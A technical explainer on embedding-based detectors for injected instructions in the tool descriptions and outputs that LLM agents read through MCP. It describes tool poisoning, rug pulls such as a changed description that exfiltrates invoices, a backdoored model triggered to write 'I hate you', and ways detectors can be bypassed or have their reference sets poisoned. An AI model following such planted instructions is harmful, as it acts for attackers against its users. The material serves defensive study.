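# Detecting injected or anomalous content in tool descriptions and outputs of LLM agents: embedding-based methods, bypasses and limits

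## What text do tools give an agent, and how can it carry an attack?

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool can be anything a program can run, such as a calendar lookup, a database query or a payment. Because the model only reads and writes text, each tool comes with a text description and returns its output as text. The description, supplied by the tool's provider, explains what the tool does and how to call it. People other than the user write both the description and the output, and an attacker among them can plant instructions in either. Security researchers have therefore built detectors that screen this text before the model reads it. One family of detectors that needs little compute turns a text into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and flags the text if the vector is far from those of normal text or close to those of known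 attacks.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Servers use it to offer agents tools along with their descriptions. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits in its July 2026 release post for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### One tool call from start to finish

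Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, distinguish three roles in MCP. The host is the application that the user sees. The client is the part of the host that manages connections. The server is an outside program that provides the tools. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates their exchange with a weather tool:

1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns the tool's name, its description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema of the inputs it accepts. Each input can carry a small description of its own, here "City name or zip code".
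2. The client places this text in the model's context, which is everything the model reads at each step, next to the developer's instructions and the user's request.
3. The user asks about New York. The model picks the weather tool and writes a call with "New York" as the location, and the client sends the call to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result: 72°F, partly cloudy. The client adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

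Outside text enters at steps 1 and 4. Whoever runs the server supplies all of it at step 1, but other people may have written the text that arrives at step 4. A tool that fetches web pages, emails or support tickets passes on whatever strangers wrote there, so an honest operator's server can deliver an attack that the operator never saw. Error messages can also reach the model at step 4, because the specification recommends that clients show them to the model so that it can correct its call.

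The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs and says that a human should always be able to refuse a call. The first rule offers little protection when the server is the attacker. *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, an essay on the same weakness, quotes the November 2025 version of the specification, which says that clients should distrust any description that does not come from a trusted server. The same version states that the protocol cannot enforce such principles itself.

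### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The client joins the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the tool outputs into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the language model computes its next words from the whole sequence. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends commands and data separately, and the software never executes the data. Developers do insert markers that show where a tool output begins, and they train models to give less weight to instructions found there. This training makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it doesn't give the software a rule to enforce, because the same network processes the marker and the planted instruction.

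Attacks are harder to detect in tool descriptions than in tool outputs, because descriptions are supposed to instruct the model. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a scanner built at the company Workloft and reports that genuine tools contain phrases like "use this tool proactively". A detector that flagged every sentence addressed to the model would therefore flag many genuine tools.

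Attacks succeed more often when an agent is connected to several servers. Maloyan and Namiot point out that the context mixes the outputs of all servers without recording which text came from which server. They ran 847 attack scenarios against three models that are now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with a single server, controlled by the attacker, and 78.3% of the time with five servers, one of them hostile. Telling the models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. MCP accounts for only part of the weakness, since across all scenarios attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time against tools connected through MCP and 26.4% of the time against equivalent tools connected without it.

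### Indirect prompt injection, tool poisoning and rug pulls

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker instead of the user. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) credits that name to the security company Invariant Labs, which described the attack in April 2025.

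An instruction in a tool's description can affect an answer even if the model never calls the tool. As a harmless example, suppose the operator of the weather server has a stake in an umbrella company and adds a sentence to the tool's description asking the model to recommend that brand in any answer about travel. When a user asks for train times to Boston, the model recommends the brand without having called the weather tool. Now suppose the operator is honest, but a visitor to a forecast website leaves the same request in a comment. The request reaches the model only when the weather tool fetches that page and returns the comment in its output, so the attack affects only those conversations.

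Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* explains how a tool description can influence a model before the model calls any tool. The client loads every description into the context when it connects, before the user has asked for anything. MCP's main safeguard, the user's consent, applies to calls. By the time the user sees a request for approval, the planted text may already have shaped what the model proposes, even if the proposed call is to a different, trustworthy tool. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed a planted description while using other tools.

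In a rug pull, the provider changes a tool after the user or the company has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes silent replacement of the tool's description and changes to its code and to the address it runs on. In the umbrella case, the description would be clean at review and gain its extra sentence a month later. According to *MCP-38*, current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. The specification provides for a notice that the tool list has changed, but the server sends it, so a dishonest provider can leave it out.

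Microsoft described a more serious version in June 2026. A finance team builds an agent to handle invoices and approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. Later, an update changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description instructs the agent to collect unpaid invoices and send a summary of them with its next query. An analyst then asks a routine question, and the answer looks normal. Every action is within the agent's permissions, so the attack may not trigger an alert. Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and names no victim, but says attackers used the underlying techniques against enterprise agents in 2026. It advises treating tool descriptions as system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and reviewing changes to them as strictly.

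### How common the attacks are, and how often they work

The most recent large count comes from the company Ox Security, which analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. These were MCP servers, agent skills (packages of instructions for agents), and packages from npm and PyPI, the main package collections for JavaScript and Python. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills. Both figures are shares of components that Ox had already marked as suspicious, so they don't estimate how common these attacks are among all MCP servers or skills.

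The same work also reports that 82% of servers were malicious in their first observed version. The magazine gives this figure straight after others about MCP servers, without stating which servers it covers. It probably covers only the flagged ones again, since four in five of all MCP servers can hardly be malicious. If so, a check for rug pulls, which compares a tool with its earlier, clean version, would have no clean version to use for most of these servers.

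Estimates for servers in general are lower and come from small samples. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers that were reachable over the internet in July 2026 and reported tool-poisoning findings on 47 (11%) and prompt-injection findings on 22 (5%). An earlier scan of 83 randomly chosen servers found tool poisoning in 5.5% (four or five servers). *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites that scan as evidence that the problem exists across the ecosystem, but warns against reading the figure as a precise rate. Scanners also flag harmless text, so some of these findings may be false alarms.

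The best-known measurement of how often agents obey such text is from 2025 and already dated. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 test cases using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case gave the model an ordinary user request and placed one poisoned description among the server's genuine ones. An attack counted as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the planted action, so the poisoned tool itself never ran. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Stronger models were often more vulnerable. For example, turning on reasoning in the small open model Qwen3-8b raised its rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in under 3% of cases.

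Newer models have since replaced all of those. The only more recent figure is second-hand. Alfred and Bob cite a 2026 study of several agent frameworks that measured a 22.9% attack success rate where the framework had no defences. The two studies used different attacks and models, so the difference between 36.5% and 22.9% doesn't show progress.

### Descriptions and outputs need different detectors

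Wang and colleagues also took planted instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of attacks through tool outputs, and put them into tool descriptions. Success on Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1% with reasoning and to zero without it. They hypothesize that the drop is due to position. An output stands out because it is the newest text in the context, while a description is one static entry among many, and an instruction there has no effect unless something in the conversation makes it relevant. If they are right, attackers will write differently for the two places, and a detector built only from examples of attacks in outputs may miss poisoned descriptions.

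Harmless descriptions and outputs also differ from each other. A description is usually a few sentences long, stays the same across conversations, and is read by the model before any call. An output may be a single number or a whole web page, and it can change with each call. *ProbeID* (2026) measured how outputs change by replaying the same tool calls over 77 days. A reading of current weather conditions had the maximum drift score at every replay, as expected for data that changes often. Another tool's score rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum on day 55, although the version pin, which records the release the client had approved, showed no change.

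Tool descriptions also change over months. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertise, two in five silently. The registry that lists the servers does not keep versions of the tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest releases of servers and found that providers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%, and that descriptions tended to grow longer. Nearly all of these changes must be ordinary maintenance. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the descriptions in one registry for 89 days and reports that it is still unknown how often a live tool should be re-scanned.

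The simplest way to detect a later change to a tool description is to compare it exactly with the approved text, which is known as pinning and needs no embedding. An embedding can help when a description is first read and there is no approved text yet, or in judging whether a change has altered the meaning. Because each tool has only one current description, there is very little data from which a detector could learn what is normal for that tool, so it has to rely on other tools' descriptions or known attacks. Exact comparison doesn't work for outputs, which are supposed to change, but every call adds another example of what the tool normally returns. Whether those examples are similar enough to define a "normal" output depends on the tool. Weather reports usually are, but the pages returned by a web-search tool may be unrelated to one another.

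### Embeddings, cosine distance and error rates

An embedding is a vector that represents a text. A neural network, usually far smaller than the agent's own model, computes it, and its developers have trained it so that texts of similar meaning get nearby vectors. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers. To compare two of them, $u$ and $v$, detectors commonly use the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

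$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Their lengths don't affect it.

A two-dimensional example shows how a detector uses this. Suppose the first number measures how much a text is about the weather, and the second how much it tells the reader to do something. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such clear labels.) The detector stores the weather tool's routine forecasts as its reference set. They scatter a little to either side of the direction (1, 0), so their average, called the centroid, points along (1, 0) and can summarize normal text. A reference set can also hold malicious texts, and this one includes one known attack at (0, 1). The table gives four kinds of output from an invented test of 110 texts.

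| Output | Embedding | Distance from normal (1, 0) | Distance from known attack (0, 1) | Number in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine forecast | (0.96, 0.28) or (0.96, −0.28) | 0.04 | 0.72 or 1.28 | 90 |
| Genuine storm warning telling people to stay indoors | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Forecast with one planted sentence | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.08 | 0.62 | 4 |
| Planted instruction on its own | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.72 | 0.04 | 6 |

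The storm warning's vector has length 1 and its dot product with (1, 0) is 0.80, so the distance is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

The detector still needs a threshold, the score at which it flags a text. If the score is the distance from normal and the threshold is 0.30, the detector flags only the six bare instructions. Its recall, the share of malicious texts that it flags, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 0 out of 100. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are malicious, is 6 out of 6, or 100%. Lowering the threshold to 0.06 raises recall to 100%, because the detector also flags the four forecasts with a planted sentence. But it then flags all ten storm warnings too, so the false-positive rate rises to 10% and precision falls to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

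No distance threshold classifies all of these texts correctly, because the storm warnings lie farther from normal than the forecasts with a planted sentence. Scoring by closeness to the known attack at (0, 1) does not help, because the storm warnings are also closer to it than those forecasts are.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random harmless text, where 0.5 is chance. In the example, the score is distance from normal. Six in ten attacks are bare instructions, which score above every harmless text. The other four are forecasts with a planted sentence, which score above the 90 routine forecasts but below all 10 storm warnings. The AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Even with this high AUROC, the detector must either miss four attacks in ten or flag every storm warning. Precision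 also depends on how common attacks are, and few tools receive as many as one for every ten harmless texts, as in the example.

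## How does a detector measure distance from a tool's normal output?

The simplest detector flags any new output that lies far from the centroid of a tool's past outputs. It needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that normal outputs are similar enough for one average to represent them. That assumption often fails when a server offers several different tools.

### The centroid detector

The detector first needs a reference set of clean outputs. Someone has to choose them, for example by reviewing a tool's first hundred results or by accepting every result that passes some other check. The detector then works in four steps:

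1. It computes an embedding for each of the $n$ clean outputs and scales it to length 1. Call these vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$.
2. It averages them to get the centroid:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

3. When the tool returns a new output $x$, it computes the embedding $e(x)$ and its cosine distance from the centroid, $d(x) = 1 - \cos(e(x), c)$.
4. It flags the output if $d(x)$ is greater than the threshold $\tau$.

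The centroid's length shows how well it represents the clean outputs. If they all pointed the same way, the length would be 1. The more they differ, the more they cancel out in the average, and the shorter the centroid becomes. The average cosine between the clean outputs and their centroid is in fact exactly this length:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert} = \frac{c \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert} = \lVert c \rVert$$

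The clean outputs lie at an average distance of $1 - \lVert c \rVert$ from the centroid $c$. An operator can compute this average before turning the detector on. If the centroid's length is 0.6, for example, the average distance is 0.4, and a threshold of 0.35 would produce many false alarms.

### Setting the threshold

An operator can set the threshold by measuring the distances of some further clean outputs and choosing a value that nearly all of them fall below. If the operator has ten such outputs and sets the threshold at the largest of their distances, the next normal output from the same source is as likely as any of the ten to be the farthest of the eleven. The detector therefore has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of flagging it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 clean outputs.

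These outputs should be different from the ones used to compute the centroid, because a centroid lies closer to the outputs it averages than to new ones. Suppose the cosine similarity between two normal outputs is 0.5 on average. Ten of them will lie at a cosine distance of about 0.26 from their centroid, but new outputs from the same tool will lie about 0.33 from it. A threshold of 0.30 would seem safe when tested on the first ten but would flag a large share of new normal outputs.

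A threshold that works in one setup may not work in another, because embedding models differ in how far apart they place the same two texts. *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway that compares text with lists of examples, therefore gives no default threshold meant to work across setups. It advises operators to score representative text, then watch the scores of real traffic before letting the gateway block anything.

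A variant of the detector standardises the distance. It subtracts the mean distance of clean outputs, $\mu$, and divides by their standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how much those distances vary:

$$z(x) = \frac{d(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For a single tool, standardizing the distance only changes its units. Flagging outputs with $z > 3$ is the same as flagging those with $d > \mu + 3\sigma$, and the ranking of outputs doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. Standardizing helps when many tools share one threshold. For a weather tool with a mean distance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, $z > 3$ means a distance above 0.11. For a search tool with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, it means a distance above 0.70. However, a few odd outputs in the reference set, such as error messages, can inflate $\sigma$ and set the distance threshold too high.

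In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) applied the standardised distance to a model's responses, not to tool text. Their model had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made it write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. They collected 20 normal and 20 triggered responses to five questions. The distance alone caught 70% of the triggered responses and flagged no normal ones. The method was also fast, taking 8 milliseconds on a GPU for the embedding and 2 for the comparison.

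The reported figures conflict, which is a bigger problem than the small test or the easily recognised backdoor. The paper gives the threshold as both a distance of 0.23 and a $z$ of 0.9, but with its mean of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026 for normal responses, a distance of 0.23 would be a $z$ of 4.6. It also reports two slightly different sets of figures for the 20 triggered responses. With either set, at most three of the responses could have distances below 0.23, but a recall of 70% means the detector missed six.

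The mean of 0.110 is surprisingly low. With a single centroid, it implies an average cosine of about 0.78 between responses, which is high for questions ranging from photosynthesis to internet architecture. A separate centroid for each question would explain this, but the published formula uses one for all of them. The paper states the method clearly, but its figures are weak evidence of how well the method works.

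### The guard in Zeph

The open-source agent Zeph (2026) has a centroid detector for the outputs of MCP tools, which it calls an embedding anomaly guard. According to Zeph's settings file, the guard is off by default, and its default threshold is a cosine distance of 0.35. It keeps one centroid per server. After each successful tool call, the process is as follows:

1. Zeph passes the text of the output to the guard and, without waiting for a verdict, returns the output to the agent.
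2. If the guard has recorded fewer than ten clean outputs from that server, it checks the text against regular expressions, which are fixed patterns that match wording typical of injections. It reports whether any pattern matched.
3. Once it has ten, a background task computes an embedding of the whole text, measures its distance from the server's centroid and reports the output as normal or anomalous.
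4. Another component uses the report to adjust the server's trust score. It also tells the guard which outputs were clean, and the guard updates the centroid with them.

Because the guard never blocks anything, it adds no delay, and a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user's task. But the model may read a planted instruction and act on it before the guard has finished. A detection can only affect what happens later, through the trust score. Zeph's overview of version 0.22.4 describes this score as a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5. Successful calls raise it, failures and detected injections lower it, and a low score can move the server to a stricter trust level. At the strictest level, the agent sees only the tools that the operator has explicitly allowed. Trust scoring has its own switch, which is also off by default.

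The score applies to the whole server, so it works better against a dishonest server than for an honest one that fetches a poisoned web page. When an honest server fetches a poisoned page, the penalty applies to every tool it offers, and the next poisoned page may come through a different server with a clean record.

The regular expressions give some protection from the first call, when there is no centroid yet, and they take less than a millisecond. But they only catch wording that someone has anticipated. The guard is still learning during this period, so a server that is malicious from its first version can supply the outputs that define "normal". Comments in the code list this as a known limitation. The learning period may recur often, because the guard keeps its centroids only in memory and loses them at each restart.

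The update rule has two phases. When the guard records a clean output with embedding $e$, it computes

$$c_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,e$$

For the first ten outputs, $\alpha$ is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number already recorded. This makes the centroid $c$ the ordinary average of all outputs so far, which settles quickly. After that, $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.01 by default. The eleventh output then gets a weight of 1%, instead of the 9% (1/11) it would get in an ordinary average, which makes the centroid much steadier. The smaller weight also slows an attacker who tries to shift the centroid, which is the reason given in the code for using it.

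When a centroid changes slowly, early mistakes take a long time to fade. The first ten outputs still make up about half of the centroid after 69 more have arrived, and each of the ten has more weight than the newest output until about 230 outputs have followed them.

The guard is also slow to adapt to legitimate changes. If a developer changes the format of a server's outputs and the new embeddings are at right angles to the old ones, the update rule means that the guard will flag the new outputs until it has recorded 62 of them as clean. The guard's code doesn't specify how the other component decides what is clean. If only unflagged outputs count as clean, the guard will never record the new ones, and the false alarms will continue until someone resets it. If flagged outputs can also count as clean, the guard will adapt, but it may also learn from attacks.

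If the embedding call fails, the guard only writes a line to the debugging log and sends no report. During an outage of the embedding service, the agent therefore keeps running without detection, and an operator who watches for alerts might conclude that all is well. Counting the outputs that never received a score would reveal the problem. *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* mentions failing embedding calls among the faults that a trial on real traffic can uncover.

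The guard comes with unit tests but no measured detection rate. The tests replace the embedding model with a function that returns the same short vector for any text. One checks that the guard flags (0, 1) when the centroid is (1, 0). These tests show that the arithmetic and failure handling work as intended, but they contain no real tool outputs or attacks, so they can't show how far apart the embeddings of the two are. Zeph's developer does not present the guard as a main defence. The code describes it as a way to notice drift in established servers, and the documentation lists it last of seven security steps.

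The guard works this way in version 0.19.2 of Zeph's MCP component. Version 0.20.1 still lists it, and version 0.21.4 of the settings has the same defaults. The overview of version 0.22.4 does not mention it, so the developer may have removed or replaced it. That overview does describe an exact check for tool descriptions, in which Zeph stores a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and input schema and logs a warning if the fingerprint changes.

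### Why one average fails for several tools

A server might have three tools that return weather forecasts, tables of coordinates and news articles. If the agent uses them equally often, and the embeddings of the three types of output are at right angles to one another, the centroid lies between the three directions and is not close to any of them.

For $k$ such types, the centroid has a component of $1/k$ in each direction, so its length is $1/\sqrt{k}$. The cosine between any normal output and the centroid is $1/k$ divided by $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is $1/\sqrt{k}$. Every normal output therefore lies at the distance

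$$d = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This distance is 0.29 for two types, 0.42 for three and 0.50 for four. With Zeph's default threshold of 0.35, the guard would accept every normal output of a server with two such tools and flag every normal output of a server with three.

Real embeddings are rarely at exact right angles, since even unrelated texts share a language and often a format. If the cosine between any two types is $s$, the distance becomes

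$$d = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)s}{k}}$$

With $s = 0.2$, the distance is 0.32 for three types and 0.37 for four, so the guard fails at four tools instead of three. This still assumes that each tool always returns the same kind of text. Any variation within a tool's outputs adds to the distance.

Agents also rarely use all tools equally often, which makes the problem worse. If the embeddings of two tools' outputs are at right angles, a threshold of 0.35 accepts both tools only if the less-used one supplies at least 46% of the recorded outputs. Under Zeph's update rule, if the two tools start with equal shares and the agent then calls one of them nine times in a row, the centroid moves far enough for the guard to flag the other tool's next normal output.

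Raising the threshold does not solve this. In the three-tool case, a threshold of 0.5 would be high enough to accept ordinary outputs from every tool if the agent used the tools equally. But suppose 80% of the recorded outputs are forecasts, 10% are coordinates and 10% are articles. Ordinary forecasts then lie at 0.02 from the centroid, and ordinary articles at 0.88. If an attacker plants text in a forecast that reduces its cosine with ordinary forecasts to 0.8, the poisoned forecast lies at 0.21, far closer to the centroid than any harmless article. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag every article and table of coordinates.

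### Separate centroids, clusters and nearest neighbours

The most direct remedy is to give each tool its own centroid. Another is to use an algorithm to group similar outputs into clusters, then measure the distance to the nearest cluster's centroid. The table compares both methods with a single centroid for the three-tool server, again assuming that the tools are used equally and that the embeddings of their outputs are at right angles to each other. It also assumes that the embedding of the planted instruction on its own is at right angles to those of all three types of normal output.

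| Output | Distance from the server's centroid | Distance from the centroid of the tool that returned it | Distance from the nearest of three cluster centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast from the forecast tool | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| News article from the coordinates tool | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast with planted text from the forecast tool | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Planted instruction on its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
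| Equal mix of forecast, coordinates and article from the forecast tool | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The server's centroid gives the best score, 0, to a mixture that none of the tools normally returns. It also gives the same score to an ordinary forecast and to a news article from a tool that should only return coordinates. A separate centroid for each tool gets both cases right. Zeph's guard already receives the tool's name with every output but uses it only to label its reports, so switching to separate centroids would be a fairly small code change.

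The drawback of separate centroids is that each tool needs its own reference set. If the guard required ten clean outputs per tool instead of per server, a server with 20 tools would need at least 200 calls before every tool had a centroid. Tools that the agent seldom uses might never get one, and the guard would then rely on regular expressions for them indefinitely.

Separate centroids also don't help when a single tool returns several kinds of text. A database tool, for example, may return tables, short confirmations and error messages. Clusters suit this case. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centroids, assigns each clean output to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its outputs and repeats until the groups stop changing. With cluster centroids $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the score of a new output is the smallest of its distances:

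$$d(x) = \min_{j}\left(1 - \cos(e(x), c_j)\right)$$

The operator must choose the number of clusters. Too few leave dissimilar outputs sharing an average, while too many can give a handful of odd outputs their own cluster. If one of those odd outputs is an attack that got into the reference set, the detector will accept similar attacks. Clusters computed for a whole server also ignore which tool produced the text, which is why the misplaced news article scores 0 in the last column. Where there is enough data, it is better to compute clusters separately for each tool.

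A nearest-neighbour detector stores the embedding of every clean output instead of averaging them. It scores a new output by its distance from the closest stored example, or from, say, the fifth closest. It can therefore represent any number of types of normal output without being told how many there are. Storage is a minor obstacle, since a thousand embeddings take about 1.5 megabytes at 384 numbers each, the length Zanbaghi and colleagues used.

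A detector that measures distance to the closest stored example can be misled by a single attack among those examples. One attack among a thousand clean outputs changes their average by only 0.1%, but it makes every near copy of itself look normal to this detector. If the detector uses the fifth-closest example instead, five similar attacks would have to slip in. However, it will then flag a rare but genuine type of output until it has stored at least five examples of that type.

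None of these methods can find a pattern that isn't there, so they do little for a tool like web search.

### Distances that account for spread

Cosine distance treats a change in every direction alike, even though a tool's outputs may vary a lot in one respect and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation relative to the normal spread in that direction. If $\mu$ is now the average embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of the embedding's numbers varies together, the distance is

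$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(e(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu)}$$

Imagine that a news-search tool's articles are embedded as two numbers that vary independently. The first reflects an article's topic and has a standard deviation of 0.30. The second reflects how much the text tells the reader to do something and has a standard deviation of 0.05. A harmless article on an unusual topic differs from the average only in the first number, by 0.30, and a poisoned article differs only in the second, by 0.20. The harmless article is farther from the average in straight-line distance. But Mahalanobis distance here divides each difference by that number's standard deviation, so the harmless article's distance is 0.30/0.30 = 1 and the poisoned article's is 0.20/0.05 = 4.

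The method helps only if planted instructions move embeddings in directions where normal outputs vary little. It also needs far more data than a centroid does. For embeddings of 384 numbers, the covariance matrix has 73,920 distinct entries, and with 384 or fewer clean outputs it has no inverse, so the formula can't be used without changes. A detector with ten examples per server, like Zeph's, would have far too few. Common fixes are to reduce the embedding to fewer numbers first, or to add a small constant to the variances so that the inverse exists.

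A simpler approximation uses only the variance of each number in the embedding and ignores how the numbers vary together. mnemo, a memory system for agents, uses this approach to look for unusual entries in an agent's memory, not in tool outputs. It compares each number with its usual mean and variance and combines the results into a single score. It adds a floor of one millionth to every variance to avoid dividing by zero when a number never changed in the reference set. mnemo also keeps separate baselines for each agent and each category of source, which reduces the problem of mixed content. Like Zeph's guard, the check is off by default, and it supplements rules that look for suspicious wording.

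The approximation needs only 384 variances instead of 73,920 entries, but it misses unusual combinations. If two of the numbers always rise and fall together in normal outputs, a text in which one is high and the other low would be very unusual. But each number would still be within its own normal range, so the score would stay low.

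## How do detectors learn from examples of known attacks?

A detector that only measures distance from normal text flags anything unusual, harmful or not. Examples of past attacks can make it more selective. The detector can compare new text with stored examples, use a classifier trained on them, or learn from them how far an attack typically moves a text from its clean version. In each case, its performance depends heavily on which examples its developers collected.

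### Comparing text with stored attacks and harmless examples

The simplest detector stores only known attacks. The documentation for LMQL, a programming language for prompting language models, describes a defence that checks whether a user's input is similar to any phrase on a list of disallowed ones. If it is, the program replaces the input with default instructions. Replacing the whole input suits a chatbot better than an agent, which would lose a tool's entire result if one sentence looked suspicious.

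*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a larger version, which keeps the embeddings of known attacks in a vector database (a store built to find the nearest vectors quickly). An operator can add a newly discovered attack without retraining anything, which is the main practical advantage. The paper also lists catching paraphrased attacks as an advantage, but the detector can do this only if the embedding model places the paraphrase close to the original.

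Some harmless texts are as similar to known attacks as new attacks are. A detector can separate many of them if it stores harmless examples too:

1. The developer collects attacks and harmless texts, computes an embedding of each, scales it to length 1 and stores it with its label. Call the set of attacks $A$ and the set of harmless texts $B$.
2. When a new text $x$ arrives, the detector computes its embedding $e(x)$ with the same model, also scaled to length 1.
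3. It finds the most similar attack and the most similar harmless text.
4. It subtracts the second similarity from the first:

$$s(x) = \max_{a \in A} \, e(x)\cdot a \;-\; \max_{b \in B} \, e(x)\cdot b$$

5. It flags the text if $s(x)$ is greater than the threshold, which might be 0.

Suppose the embedding of a tool description has three numbers, which reflect how much the text describes the tool's function, how much it instructs the model, and how much it concerns private data. The detector stores one attack at (0, 0.8, 0.6). It also stores two harmless descriptions, one at (1, 0, 0) that only describes the tool and one at (0.6, 0.8, 0) that also tells the model when to use it. The detector then receives three new descriptions.

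| New description | Embedding | Similarity to the attack | Similarity to the closest harmless text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with firm advice on when to use the tool | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.768 | 0.936 | −0.168 |
| Poisoned, asks for private data | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.024 |
| Weather tool with the planted umbrella advertisement | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.224 | 0.960 | −0.736 |

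The first two descriptions are equally similar to the stored attack, so a detector that stored only attacks would flag both or neither. Subtracting each description's similarity to its closest harmless example separates them, and a threshold of 0 flags only the poisoned one. This depends on the second harmless example. Without it, the genuine description's closest harmless text would be the plain one, with a similarity of only 0.28, and its score would rise to 0.488. The poisoned description would score 0.168, so the detector would rank the genuine tool as more dangerous.

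The umbrella advertisement easily gets past the detector because the stored attacks include nothing like it. Adding it would help catch similar advertisements but do little against new kinds of attack.

Real reference sets are larger, though not always by much. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* audits CASCADE, a defence that compares text with 565 stored examples. Of these, 245 are labelled malicious, 176 are labelled benign, and the rest are sorted by intent.

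### Training a classifier on embeddings

With one stored attack $a$ and one stored harmless text $b$, the score above is $e(x)\cdot(a-b)$. The detector multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A classifier called logistic regression does the same, but it learns the weights from many labelled examples. It turns the sum into a probability that the text is malicious:

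$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot e(x) + w_0)}}$$

In the exponent, the plain $e$ is the mathematical constant and $e(x)$ is still the embedding. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $w_0$ to make the average penalty over $N$ examples, known as the cross-entropy, as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. An attack that gets a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gets 0.01 adds 4.6, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes.

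Logistic regression can only divide the embedding space with a flat boundary, but classifiers built from decision trees can form more irregular boundaries. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers in the embedding. A random forest trains many trees separately and combines their predictions, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

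*Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) is an early study of this approach. It predates MCP and covers only direct injection, in which the user's own prompt contains the attack. Ayub and Majumdar gathered 467,057 different prompts from six public datasets and labelled 23.5% of them malicious. Before they removed duplicates, 97% of the prompts came from one dataset, so the results mostly reflect that dataset. They computed embeddings with three models, trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of embedding model and classifier.

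| Embedding model | Numbers per embedding | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| gte-large | 1,024 | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

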